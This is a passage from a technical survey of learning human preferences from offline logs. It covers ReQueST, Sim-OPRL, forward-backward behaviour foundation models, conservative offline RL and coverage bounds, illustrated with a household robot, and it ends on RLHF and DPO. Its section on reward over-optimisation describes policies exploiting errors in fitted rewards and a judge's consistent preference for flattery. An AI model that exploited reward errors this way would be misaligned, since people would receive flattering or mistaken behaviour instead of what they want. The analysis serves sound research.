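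Tests of ReQueST used simulated users. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap in the far corner. During training it started a long way from the trap, so methods that learned from its real movements got no data about the trap. In the test it started next to the trap, and agents trained by those methods got caught 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model had learned from a simulated user's answers about imagined positions all over the map. It recognised every unsafe state, and the agent that used it never entered the trap.

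The clips with the highest predicted reward also exposed an error in the reward model. From the first demonstrations, the model had learned to predict higher reward the further the agent moved up and to the right, even beyond the goal. ReQueST generated clips of the agent in the top right corner, and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

This test strongly favoured imagined clips. Reddy and colleagues designed the map so that real movements would miss the trap, and they coded the rules of motion by hand, so ReQueST didn't have to learn them. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, real clips worked as well as imagined ones or better. Imagined clips are therefore mainly useful when the finished policy will face situations missing from the log.

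### When the model imagines the impossible

A racing game was a harder test for ReQueST because the system had to learn from images how the car moved. The clips it generated at first were incomprehensible, even with a high $\lambda$, so Reddy and colleagues started each clip from a real recorded state and restricted how far it could depart from the model's predictions. Clips that followed the predictions exactly gave the best results. Without the restriction, the search for a novel clip sent the car towards the blank space at the edge of the map.

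ReQueST still beat the methods that used real clips in this game. The clips with the lowest predicted reward helped most because they showed the car leaving the road, which it rarely did otherwise.

An obviously impossible clip wastes one of the tenant's answers, but one that is wrong and looks plausible can do more harm. Suppose the model's training data has no examples of the robot taking a corner at speed with a full tray, and the model wrongly predicts that the tray will stay level. The tenant watches a clip of a fast, tidy delivery and prefers it to a slow one. Her answer is a good judgment of the clip, but the reward model may learn from it to favor fast cornering, and the real robot will spill her tea. Some answers are still useful despite this kind of error. If she says that she wants mugs on the left-hand shelf, it doesn't matter that the imagined robot reached the shelf in an impossible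 way.

Collecting data for the model by random exploration is as risky as collecting any random log. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a system can reuse the model for any number of later tasks, and that the data could instead come from safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

### Imagining only plausible policies

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine imagined clips with questions about the best policy. Their method, Sim-OPRL, also protects against errors in the model of the world:

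1. Train five models on the log to predict what each action leads to.
2. Train five reward models on the person's answers so far.
3. For each reward model, find the policy that would do best in the imagined world, with a penalty for steps on which the models of the world disagree.
4. Run these policies in the imagined world and show the person the two resulting trajectories whose comparison the reward models disagree about most.
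5. Add the answer and repeat from step 2.

Each policy in step 3 would be the right one if its reward model were correct, so every question helps to choose between serious candidates. The penalty keeps the clips close to what the log supports. Suppose one model predicts a 90% chance that the tray survives a turn and another predicts 40%. The method adds the differences over both outcomes, $0.5+0.5=1$, and multiplies the total by the largest possible return, say 10. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 5 points, so the turn will appear in a clip only if a candidate policy can gain more than 5 points from it.

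Pace and colleagues compared Sim-OPRL with their own version of OPRL and with an online method that tests its candidate policies in the real environment. They counted how many answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 100-point scale.

| Task | Recorded clips, chosen by disagreement | Imagined clips (Sim-OPRL) | Live trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state example | 30 | 4 | 4 |
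| Grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The five-state example shows most clearly why imagined clips can help. Every recorded trajectory included the one bad state, so comparing them revealed little about how bad it was. Sim-OPRL could generate a trajectory that avoided the bad state and compare it with one that didn't.

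The sepsis task simulates patients in intensive care. At each step the policy decides whether to give antibiotics, whether to give a drug that acts on blood pressure, and whether to ventilate the patient. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and the reward depends only on whether the patient survives. The log contains 10,000 simulated patients whose treatment was close to the best available, with some random variation. Live trials needed a third as many answers as Sim-OPRL, partly because the trials also improved the model of the world. In a hospital, however, live trials would mean experimenting on patients.

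Pace and colleagues suggest that hospitals might also prefer to show experts imagined patients because access to real records is restricted. However, no clinician took part. All the answers came from the simulator's true reward, which could score an imagined patient even if the recovery made no medical sense. Such a recovery might confuse a doctor, and 225 comparisons is a lot to ask a doctor to make.

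The comparison may also be slightly unfair to OPRL. To save computing time, Pace and colleagues limited it to 45 candidate pairs per question, and the OPRL user study suggests that choosing by disagreement works well only with a large pool. Sim-OPRL's advantage looks smaller when each method gets the same number of answers. With 30 answers and a random log of the running robot, Sim-OPRL's policy scored 49 and OPRL's scored 47, well within the margin of error. With a log that included expert behaviour, they scored 80 and 72.

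Imagined clips are only as good as the log that trained the model behind them. Pace and colleagues derive an estimate that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the shortfall from the best return that the operator will accept, and $\epsilon_T$ is the shortfall that errors in the model of the world would cause even if the system knew the true reward. If the operator accepts a shortfall of 20 and the model's errors cost 10, raising that cost to 15 would quadruple the number of answers. Their experiments with the five-state example agree with the general pattern, since smaller logs required more questions. A log of perfect behaviour was also a poor source, because every trajectory was the same and the models had nothing to learn from.

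In the same example, removing the penalty for uncertain steps from either the imagined clips or the final policy made the results worse. But the penalty works only where the models of the world disagree. All five learn from the same log, so if the robot always carried its trays slowly, they may all predict that a tray stays level at speed. The penalty would then be zero, and the tenant would see a smooth delivery that the real robot cannot make.

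## Learning how the world works first, then inferring the intent

OPRL infers what the tenant wants and then trains a policy for her on the whole log. It must repeat that training for the next tenant, even though the floors, the furniture and the robot's arm are the same. Before a tenant arrives, a system can instead turn the log into a compact description of where each way of acting leads, which doesn't depend on who the tenant is. Her intent then becomes a short list of numbers, often 50 or 100, that picks out one way of acting.

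### Where each way of acting leads

Suppose the robot can be in only three places: the hallway, the rug and the shelf. Once it reaches the shelf, it stays there. From the hallway, it can cross the rug, taking one step to reach the rug and another to reach the shelf. Or it can try to squeeze past the sofa, which gets it to the shelf on one try in three and otherwise leaves it in the hallway. The table shows the expected number of steps the robot spends in each place, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

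| Route from the hallway | Hallway | Rug | Shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Past the sofa | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

Each row is a *successor measure*, the expected discounted time that a policy spends in each state. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ with action $a$, it is

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s')=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=s'\mid s,a,\pi)$$

The value of a route is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward for that place. If a tenant gives the shelf a reward of 1 and doesn't care about the rest, crossing the rug is worth 8.1 and the sofa route 7.5. If the next tenant also gives the shelf 1 but gives the rug −1, crossing the rug is worth 7.2, so the robot should go past the sofa. The table is the same for both tenants, and a log without rewards is enough to fill it in.

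A real robot has far too many states for a table. *Successor features* count a few features of the states instead. If $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and the reward is a weighted sum of them, then

$$r(s)=\phi(s)^{\top}w,\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w$$

where $\psi^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted total of each feature and the weights $w$ describe what the person wants. With the features "on the rug" and "at the shelf", the two routes have successor features of (0.9, 8.1) and (0, 7.5), and the second tenant's weights are (−1, 1). But if she also hates a creaky floorboard in the hallway, no weights on these two features can express that. Somebody, or something, has to choose the right features beforehand.

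### Features from earlier tasks

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) gets the features from earlier tasks. Its method, BASIS, trains on several tasks that share the same physics but have different, known rewards. It learns one set of features for all the tasks and separate weights for each. Since the same features have to represent every reward, they tend to capture what matters to someone pursuing a goal in that world.

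BASIS then receives demonstrations, without rewards, of a new goal. It starts from the average of the old weights and assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational. It adjusts the weights until the demonstrated actions become probable. It also adjusts the successor features, because the best way to reach the new goal may differ from any behaviour it has already learned.

In one test, each practice task rewarded picking one kind of fruit, and the new demonstrator wanted 80% red fruit, 20% orange and no green. With less than a third of the demonstrations, BASIS did better than three rival methods that used all of them, and the same was true in two driving tests. On a simulated highway, BASIS kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the closest rival. But after 10,000 fruit-picking demonstrations, its policy still earned 15 points less than the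 demonstrator's 40.

Without the practice tasks, BASIS still matched or beat the other methods at fruit-picking and on the highway, so successor features alone probably account for much of the gain there. It did poorly without practice on a roundabout, which was more complex.

BASIS practises by live trial and error in a simulator, on tasks that someone designed to resemble the new one. This makes it difficult to apply to the household robot, whose eight months of aimless recordings contain no tasks or rewards.

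### Learning the description from the log alone

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need for practice tasks. Their *forward–backward* (FB) method learns the features and the policies together from recorded steps, by splitting the successor measure into two parts:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The forward map $F$ summarises where the robot will go from here, and the backward map $B$ summarises how it can get to $s'$. Each produces a list of $d$ numbers. Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the log spent in $s'$, and $z$ is another list of $d$ numbers that identifies the policy the robot is following.

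To find the value of an action, multiply the successor measure by the reward and add up over all states, as in the table. $F$ doesn't depend on $s'$, so it comes out of the sum, and what remains is

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[B(s)\,r(s)\right]$$

This is the average of $B(s)$ over the log, with each state weighted by its reward. The value of an action is then $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top}z_r$, and the policy picks the action with the highest value:

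$$\pi_{z}(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$$

The same list $z$ encodes the reward and specifies the policy. In every state, the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ takes the action that is best for $r$ if the robot keeps following $\pi_{z_r}$ afterwards. No single change of action can improve such a policy, which in a Markov decision process means it is optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for every bounded reward function $r$ if $F$ and $B$ are exact.

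Training uses the fact that the discounted time in a state equals 1 if the robot is there now, or 0 otherwise, plus $\gamma$ times the discounted time counted from the next step. The system draws a recorded step and a random $z$, and adjusts $F$ and $B$ until the two sides match. It can reuse each recorded step with any number of $z$ values. Doubling $B$ and halving $F$ would leave their product unchanged, so training also includes a term that fixes the scale of $B$, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

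$F$ is awkward to train because it describes where the policies lead, and the policies depend on $F$, so the training target keeps changing. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler version that trains $F$ and $B$ on the actions recorded in the log, which don't change during training, and derives the policies from $F$.

### What a short list leaves out

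With three states, three numbers are enough for an exact description, and $z$ can be the list of rewards, (0, −1, 1). With fewer numbers, $z$ can't describe every set of rewards, because any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with $B$ counts as zero. Suppose $B$ has to give the hallway and the rug the same code, and the log records equal time in both. The tenant's −1 for the rug then has the same effect as −0.5 for each place. The estimated value of crossing the rug becomes 7.15 and that of the sofa route 6.25, so the robot crosses the rug, which she wanted it to avoid. Touati and Ollivier observed this kind of blurring between nearby states in their experiments, although long-range behaviour was preserved.

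A designer who knows what people are likely to care about can train $B$ on only those parts of the state, such as the robot's position. $B$ can then capture finer distinctions about position, but it can't represent preferences about anything else.

Touati and Ollivier also bound how much imperfect training can reduce the policy's return, but the bound is loose. At $\gamma=0.9$, the products of $F$ and $B$ average 10 over the log. An average error of 0.1 in these products could reduce the return by up to 3 points, out of a maximum of 10. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments.

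### From scores or a demonstration to the vector

If the tenant scores a sample of recorded moments, the system can apply the formula directly by multiplying each moment's $B$ by its score and averaging the results. For a single target, the vector is just $B$ of the target state. To avoid the rug on the way to the shelf, the system can subtract some multiple of $B(\text{rug})$ from $B(\text{shelf})$. None of this requires further training. But the scored moments have to be representative of the log. If most of them come from the kitchen, the kitchen will count too heavily unless the system corrects for it.

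A demonstration works too, even without any scores. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, average $B$ over the states that the demonstrator visited:

$$z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}B(s_t)$$

This is the same formula, with a reward that is higher for places that the demonstrator visited often but that appear rarely in the log. A "behaviour foundation model" learns a range of policies in advance and then selects one on request.

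Pirotta and colleagues tested this on 21 tasks in four simulated settings, with one demonstration per task. The averaging method reached 68.8% of the demonstrator's return and took under five seconds to produce a policy. The best conventional method in the comparison, which trained a new policy for each demonstration, reached 70.0% and took about seven hours. Copying the demonstrated actions reached 30.9%.

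Averaging treats everything on the demonstrator's path as something she wants. If the tenant steers the robot across the rug because that is the quickest way, the vector includes a reward for being on the rug. BASIS is less likely to make this mistake because it infers which reward would make her choices sensible, and taking the quickest way across the rug is sensible even for someone who doesn't care about the rug. The average also ignores the order of the states, which did no harm in these tests because each state included the body's speed.

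Another version by Pirotta and colleagues preserves the order of the demonstration by always aiming for the state ten steps ahead. It did even better, at 76.6%, and could follow a sequence of yoga poses that no single reward explains. But it can only retrace one recording, without inferring what the demonstrator wanted, and it has nothing to aim for once the recording ends.

The demonstrators in the main tests were programs trained on the true rewards, and the logs came from a program that sought out unfamiliar situations in the simulator. These logs are much more varied than most household recordings.

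### From comparisons to the vector

Yang and colleagues, in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, find the vector from comparisons of clips. Their method, FB-PbRL, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $B$. Because training fixes the scale of $B$, the weights are approximately $z$ itself. If $z_\sigma$ is the average of $B$ over a clip, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

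$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z\cdot(z_{\sigma^+}-z_{\sigma^-})}}$$

Suppose $B$ has two numbers, which average (0.8, 0.1) over the preferred clip and (0.2, 0.5) over the rejected one. With $z=(1,0)$, the model gives her answer a probability of 65%. Training moves $z$ towards the preferred clip's average and away from the rejected one's. One step of size 1 takes $z$ to about (1.21, −0.14) and raises the probability to 69%.

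The only unknown is $z$, and the loss is convex in $z$, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Fitting a neural network to the same answers has no such guarantee, and the result can depend on the random starting weights. In practice, FB-PbRL also rescales $z$ to a fixed length after each step. This keeps $z$ from growing without limit when the answers are few and consistent, but the convexity argument then doesn't strictly cover the algorithm.

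Searching alone may fail because the model was trained in advance on random values of $z$ and may be inaccurate near the one that fits this tenant. FB-PbRL therefore continues training once it has her answers. It alternates between improving $z$, adjusting $B$ so that the clips she preferred lie closer to $z$, correcting $F$ and $B$ against the log, and updating the policy for the current $z$, all without adding new data to the log.

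### How well the comparisons worked

Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on exploratory logs of four simulated bodies, with 5 million steps for each. Software made 2,000 comparisons per task using the true return. The table shows average scores out of 1,000 over four tasks per body. For the cheetah, the search-only figure is the average of the four scores Yang and colleagues list, although they print that average as 345.

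| Body | OPRL | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Cheetah | 276 | 424 | 622 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point in a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The fine-tuned version did best on every body, and by a wide margin on the walker. The search alone also beat OPRL except in the maze, where it mostly failed. Knowing where actions lead clearly helps, but looking up a vector only partly captures a new person's intent. Fine-tuning also takes longer. For the four walker tasks, it took 50 hours of computing on top of 18.5 hours of training in advance, while OPRL took 44 hours in all. FB-PbRL overtook the best rival within about an hour of fine-tuning, so an operator could stop early. A fine-tuned model is also specialised for one tenant, so the operator would need to keep the original for the next.

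On the four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. But answering 200 comparisons would still take a tenant a long evening, and OPRL used only 15 in its small maze.

In the maze, the point starts in the top-left room and has to reach the centre of one of four rooms. FB-PbRL scored 927 for the goal in the starting room and 6 for the one in the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score to the log, which contained few visits to that room. But the ordinary FB method averaged 236 on the same goal when it had true rewards for 10,000 recorded steps, though its results varied greatly between runs. The log must therefore have contained some evidence of how to get there. A shortage of useful clips probably lowered FB-PbRL's score further, because comparing two clips that both stay far from the goal gives almost no information about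 it.

This failure also shows that a check on the reward can be misleading. Yang and colleagues measured how closely a weighted sum of $B$ could match the true reward in each task, and the error was smallest for the bottom-right goal. This is probably because the log contains almost no rewarded states for that goal, so predicting zero everywhere gives almost no error.

They also tried three sets of answers from real people. In the pen tasks, a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position.

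| Task | Human answers | FB-PbRL | DPPO | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, log of human demonstrations | 100 | 70 | 76 | 5 |
| Pen, log from a policy copying people | 100 | 89 | 75 | 14 |
| Press a button from above (success rate) | 200 | 71% | 50% | 70% |

These results are respectable but hard to interpret. For the pen, 60% of the human answers in the first set and 55% in the second contradicted the true reward, so they agreed with it less often than random answers would. The annotators may have cared about something else, or found the clips hard to judge. For the pen, FB-PbRL also needed an extra term that pulls the policy towards recorded actions, and the recordings already showed people, or a policy that imitated them, doing the task. Its pen scores are therefore weak evidence that it learned from the answers.

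### Human bodies and unspoken wishes

Until recently, FB methods had worked only on toy problems and fairly simple movement, using logs from undirected exploration, according to *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024). The paper's improved version matched ordinary offline reinforcement learning on one group of tasks, even though the ordinary learner trained on each task separately with all the rewards.

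In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Meta Motivo, to move a simulated human body with 69 controls. They trained it partly on 29 hours of motion capture and rewarded it for moving like the recorded people. On 45 new reward functions, it reached on average 61% of the score of a policy trained specifically for each one, and a larger version reached 72%.

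Although Meta Motivo scored lower, 50 people who compared clips from the two systems judged them about equally successful at the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo more natural in 83% of cases and the specially trained policy more natural in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't penalize flailing arms, though most people would rather not have them. The motion-capture recordings supplied that missing preference. They can also limit the system, since Meta Motivo struggled with movements on the ground that were far from anything in the recordings.

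Meta Motivo learned through 30 million steps of live practice in a simulator. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline learner on a fixed log of all that experience, it did substantially worse. For a body this complicated, even a large and varied log did not replace live practice.

### When the world changes after the log

Suppose someone pushes the sofa against the wall and blocks the gap. The tenant's wishes haven't changed, but the model's value of 7.5 for the sofa route is now wrong. The robot will push at the sofa forever and earn nothing, when crossing the rug would earn 7.2. Her vector can't fix this, because the mistake is in $F$. Retraining $F$ and $B$ on new recordings would fix it, but would also change what the numbers in $z$ mean. An operator should keep the tenant's original scores or comparisons so that the system can calculate a new vector without asking her again.

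Another approach is to train for many possible worlds from the start. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a model that runs on a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. While training it in a simulator, they varied the friction, the weight of the robot's limbs and the position of its joints, and they pushed the robot. The policy's input includes the robot's recent movements as well as its current position, so it can adapt to how the body is responding. Training for robustness seems to reduce performance somewhat. In simulation, the model averaged 222 on reward tasks, compared with 299 for an idealised version that had full information and fixed physics. But moving it to a different simulator lowered the score only to 207.

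*BFM-Zero* also improves a vector by trying variations of it in the simulator and keeping those that work best, without retraining the networks. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) searches for a better vector with a small number of live trials. Searching over 100 numbers takes far fewer trials than learning a policy from scratch, but in a home each trial would still happen around people.

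Other work tries to recognise the change. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) adds a network that reads long sequences of experience and encodes how the world currently behaves, so that the model can tell a blocked gap from an open one. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) focuses on inferring the vector from demonstrations reliably despite such changes. If the tenant demonstrates after the sofa has moved, she will steer the robot across the rug because there is no other way through, and a system that relies on the old log could easily infer that she likes the robot to go that way. The robot's body can also change. *CrossBFM* (2026) trains a single space of vectors for humanoids with different bodies, so that a vector found on one robot could carry over to its replacement.

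## Acting on the inferred intent without trials

After scoring every step in the log, the system must turn those scores into a policy. Even if the scores match the tenant's wishes exactly, the policy that looks best can be terrible in her flat, because the log contains only a few of the actions the robot could take.

### One bad guess

Many learners set the value of an action to its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

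$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum includes every action the robot could take in $s'$, even those it never took there. A neural network has to estimate the values of those untried actions from similar ones, and the maximum tends to pick the action whose value the network overestimates most.

Suppose the robot is carrying hot tea and reaches a corner where it has always either turned slowly or stopped. In this made-up example, an action recorded $n$ times has a penalty of $4/\sqrt{n}$, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. An action that isn't in the log has a penalty of 20.

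| Action at the corner | Times recorded | True value | Estimate | Penalty | Estimate after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn slowly | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Stop and wait | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Turn fast | 0 | −10 | 8 | 20 | −12 |

Without the penalty, the robot turns fast and spills the tea. The error also spreads to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step that leads to the corner should be worth $0.9\times5=4.5$, but the learner values it at $0.9\times8=7.2$. The robot would therefore wrongly reject a longer route worth 6 that avoids the corner. With the penalty, the learner values the step at about 4.1 and the longer route at 5.6, if that route appears 100 times in the log, so the robot takes the longer route. The penalty doesn't have to be accurate, since anything above 3.4 would have ruled out the fast turn.

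A robot that learned by live exploration would make this mistake too, but it would lower its estimate after spilling the tea. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the problem *extrapolation error* and points out that a learner with a fixed log never corrects it. The researchers trained two copies of a standard algorithm at the same time on the same recordings of a simulated hopping robot, but let only one copy choose the robot's actions. The copy that did not choose the actions did much worse in every trial. When they gave the algorithm a million steps of expert behaviour, it soon abandoned the expert's actions for ones it overvalued, and failed. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result on Atari games, where the algorithms it tested did worse than the policy that produced their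 log.

Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy is to train a model to propose actions like those in the log and have the policy choose from its proposals. They proved that a simple version does at least as well as the recorded behaviour if actions have predictable results and the robot starts from a recorded state.

### Copying, penalising and staying inside the log

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) describes a simpler remedy, AWR, the weighted copying that OPRL mostly used. Each recorded action gets a weight of $\exp(A/\lambda)$, where the advantage $A$ is how much more the action earned than is usual in that state, and $\lambda$ sets how selective the copying is. At the corner, the log has 80% slow turns and 20% stops, with an average value of 4.4. The advantages are 0.6 and −2.4, so with $\lambda=1$ the weights are 1.82 and 0.09, and the new policy turns slowly 99% of the time. It doesn't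 turn fast because the log has no fast turns to copy.

AWR estimates an action's value from the reward that followed it in the recordings. If the robot moved slowly after the corner, reaching the corner will look less valuable than it could be, even if other recordings show how to continue efficiently. This makes it harder to combine parts of different trips.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, keeps the maximum but lowers the values of actions that the log doesn't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add this penalty to the usual training loss:

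$$\alpha\left(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

The first part mostly pushes down the highest estimates. At the corner, 95% of the push falls on the fast turn. The second part pushes the estimates for recorded actions back up. Levine and colleagues explain that the usual loss also ties those estimates to the observed results, whereas nothing counteracts the push on the fast turn's estimate.

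Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value, though estimates for single actions can still be too high. Their derivation assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in each recorded state, so it doesn't strictly cover an action like the fast turn. In experiments, CQL often earned two to five times the return of earlier methods. It may suit random logs less well, since *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance on a walking and a running task fell as the share of random data rose.

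Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with an *expectile*, an average that gives extra weight to high values. They choose the value of a state, $V(s)$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}\left[\,\left|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\right|u^2\,\right],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

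where $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$, this gives the ordinary average, 4.4 at the corner. It gives 4.7 with $\tau=0.7$ and 4.9 with $\tau=0.9$, and approaches 5, the value of the best recorded action, as $\tau$ approaches 1. The mistaken 8 never enters the calculation. IQL then sets the value of each recorded action to its reward plus the discounted $V$ of the next state, and extracts a policy with AWR's weights. Because it carries values back over many steps, it can stitch. Kostrikov and colleagues found that it did much better than methods like AWR on mazes that require stitching.

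IQL still needs tuning. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting $\tau$ too high cut IQL's total score by 16%, and not normalising the rewards cut it by 17%. Normalisation matters here because the scale of a reward fitted to a person's comparisons depends on how consistently they answered.

### How much the log has to cover

A formal definition of coverage compares how often the new policy would take each action in each state with how often the log contains it:

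$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the share of the policy's steps and $\mu$ is the corresponding share of the log's steps. If slow turns at the corner would make up 20% of the robot's steps but are only 2% of the log's, the ratio for those turns is 10. If the log has no such turns, $C$ is infinite. The log covers the policy if $C$ is finite, and covers it well if $C$ is small.

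Learning from comparisons can require more than this. Suppose every recorded trip either crosses the rug and ends at the shelf, or passes the sofa and ends at the sink, and the tenant prefers the first kind. If she likes the shelf and mildly dislikes the rug, the robot should pass the sofa and go to the shelf. If she likes the rug and mildly dislikes the shelf, that would be the worst possible trip. The log contains every step of that trip, but comparing whole trips cannot show which explanation of her preference is right.

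*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proved that when people compare whole trajectories, a log that covers the policy's single steps is not always enough, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. The log may have to cover the policy's whole trajectories, and the ratio for a trajectory can be far larger than for a single step. A ratio of 2 at each of ten steps can become $2^{10}=1{,}024$ for the trajectory. Shorter clips should help, since the tenant could then compare the rug with the sofa directly.

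### Two sources of error

In their analysis of OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues separate what the system doesn't know about the world from what it doesn't know about the person. They show that the policy's average return falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}L_{\text{world}}}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,d\,L_{\text{reward}}}{K(1-\gamma)}}$$

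The first term depends on $N$, the size of the log, and the second on $K$, the number of questions. $C^\dagger$ measures how well the log covers the best policy and is never larger than $C$. $L_{\text{world}}$ and $L_{\text{reward}}$ are logarithms that grow slowly with the amount of data and the number of candidates the system considers. The candidates are value functions and policies for $L_{\text{world}}$, and reward differences for $L_{\text{reward}}$. $d$ measures how complicated those reward differences can be, and $\kappa$ depends on how people's answers relate to the rewards.

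Suppose the first term is 6 points and the second is 8. Ignoring the logarithms, asking four times as many questions would cut the second term to 4, but the tenant's answers would not reduce the first. If $C^\dagger$ were four times as large, the first term would double to 12, and the logged dataset would have to be four times as large to bring it back to 6. Planning further ahead also increases both terms. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by about 3.

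However, this version of the bound assumes that the judge compares fresh clips of candidate policies, which would require running those policies. For clips from the log, Yang and colleagues add a third term of roughly $\sqrt{C/(N(1-\gamma))}$, ignoring another logarithm, where $C$ is now a ratio of state visits. Poor coverage therefore gives the system both worse evidence about the world and worse clips to ask about. Pace and colleagues derive a bound with a similar split for their method. With imagined clips, coverage no longer affects the part due to the person's answers, but it still affects the part due to the world.

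Zhan and colleagues study a log of trajectories that people have already compared. Their method, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. It scores each policy using whichever of these functions is least favourable to that policy, then picks the policy with the highest score. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the score measures how much better the policy does than a reference, usually the recorded behaviour.

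| | Yang and colleagues (OPRIDE) | Zhan and colleagues (FREEHAND) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the comparisons | The system, one at a time | Nobody; the set is fixed in advance |
| Evidence about the world | A separate log without answers | The compared trajectories, or a known model |
| What the candidates must include | The true return function, the best policy and its values | The true reward function and, if unknown, the true rule for next states |
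| What the log must cover | The best policy | Whichever policy is the standard of comparison |

Both analyses also assume that answers follow a known formula such as the Bradley–Terry model. Neither gives an operator a reliable number, because the constants are unknown and the analysed algorithms search whole sets of functions, which a real system can only approximate with a few networks.

FREEHAND does guarantee that, if the world's behaviour is known, the new policy will with high probability earn at least as much on average as the recorded behaviour. This is reassuring for safety if a careful person steered the robot, but it provides very little assurance if the log is random.

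### When the reward itself is wrong

Pessimism about unseen actions doesn't fix errors in the reward. Suppose 100 well-recorded ways of clearing a table are all worth 5 to the tenant, but their fitted scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 7.5 on average, and the robot will choose that way only because its score has the largest error. This problem, called *reward over-optimisation*, gets worse when the robot has more behaviours to choose from, or when the scores are fitted to few answers and so have larger errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a proof that maximising the best-fitting reward can fail in cases where a pessimistic version learns about as fast as any method could.

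FREEHAND's worst-case rule is one defence. Suppose two reward functions fit the answers equally well. Policy A outscores the recorded behaviour by 12 under one and 2 under the other, while policy B outscores it by 7 and 6. A is better on average, but the rule picks B because its worst case is better. Applying the rule exactly is too slow for large problems, so Pace and colleagues approximate it by penalising disagreement among their reward models and among their models of the world. OPRIDE instead shortens the planning horizon where its value estimates vary most.

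These defences catch only errors on which the candidate rewards differ, so they miss a judge's consistent preference for flattery. Someone also has to decide how strong the penalties should be. Pessimism can produce good behaviour even from a wrong reward, so a well-behaved robot may not have learned what she wants.

### Fixed answers and fresh samples in language models

Developers of language models also choose between a fixed record and fresh behaviour, but a model can write a new answer without anyone having to read it. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons. The language model then writes new answers and trains on the scores that the reward model gives them. To limit over-optimisation, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

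$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the user's request, $y$ is an answer that the current model $\pi$ writes, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the new answers, and trains on the recorded pairs alone. Its derivation starts from the same objective, and some researchers had described the two as equivalent.

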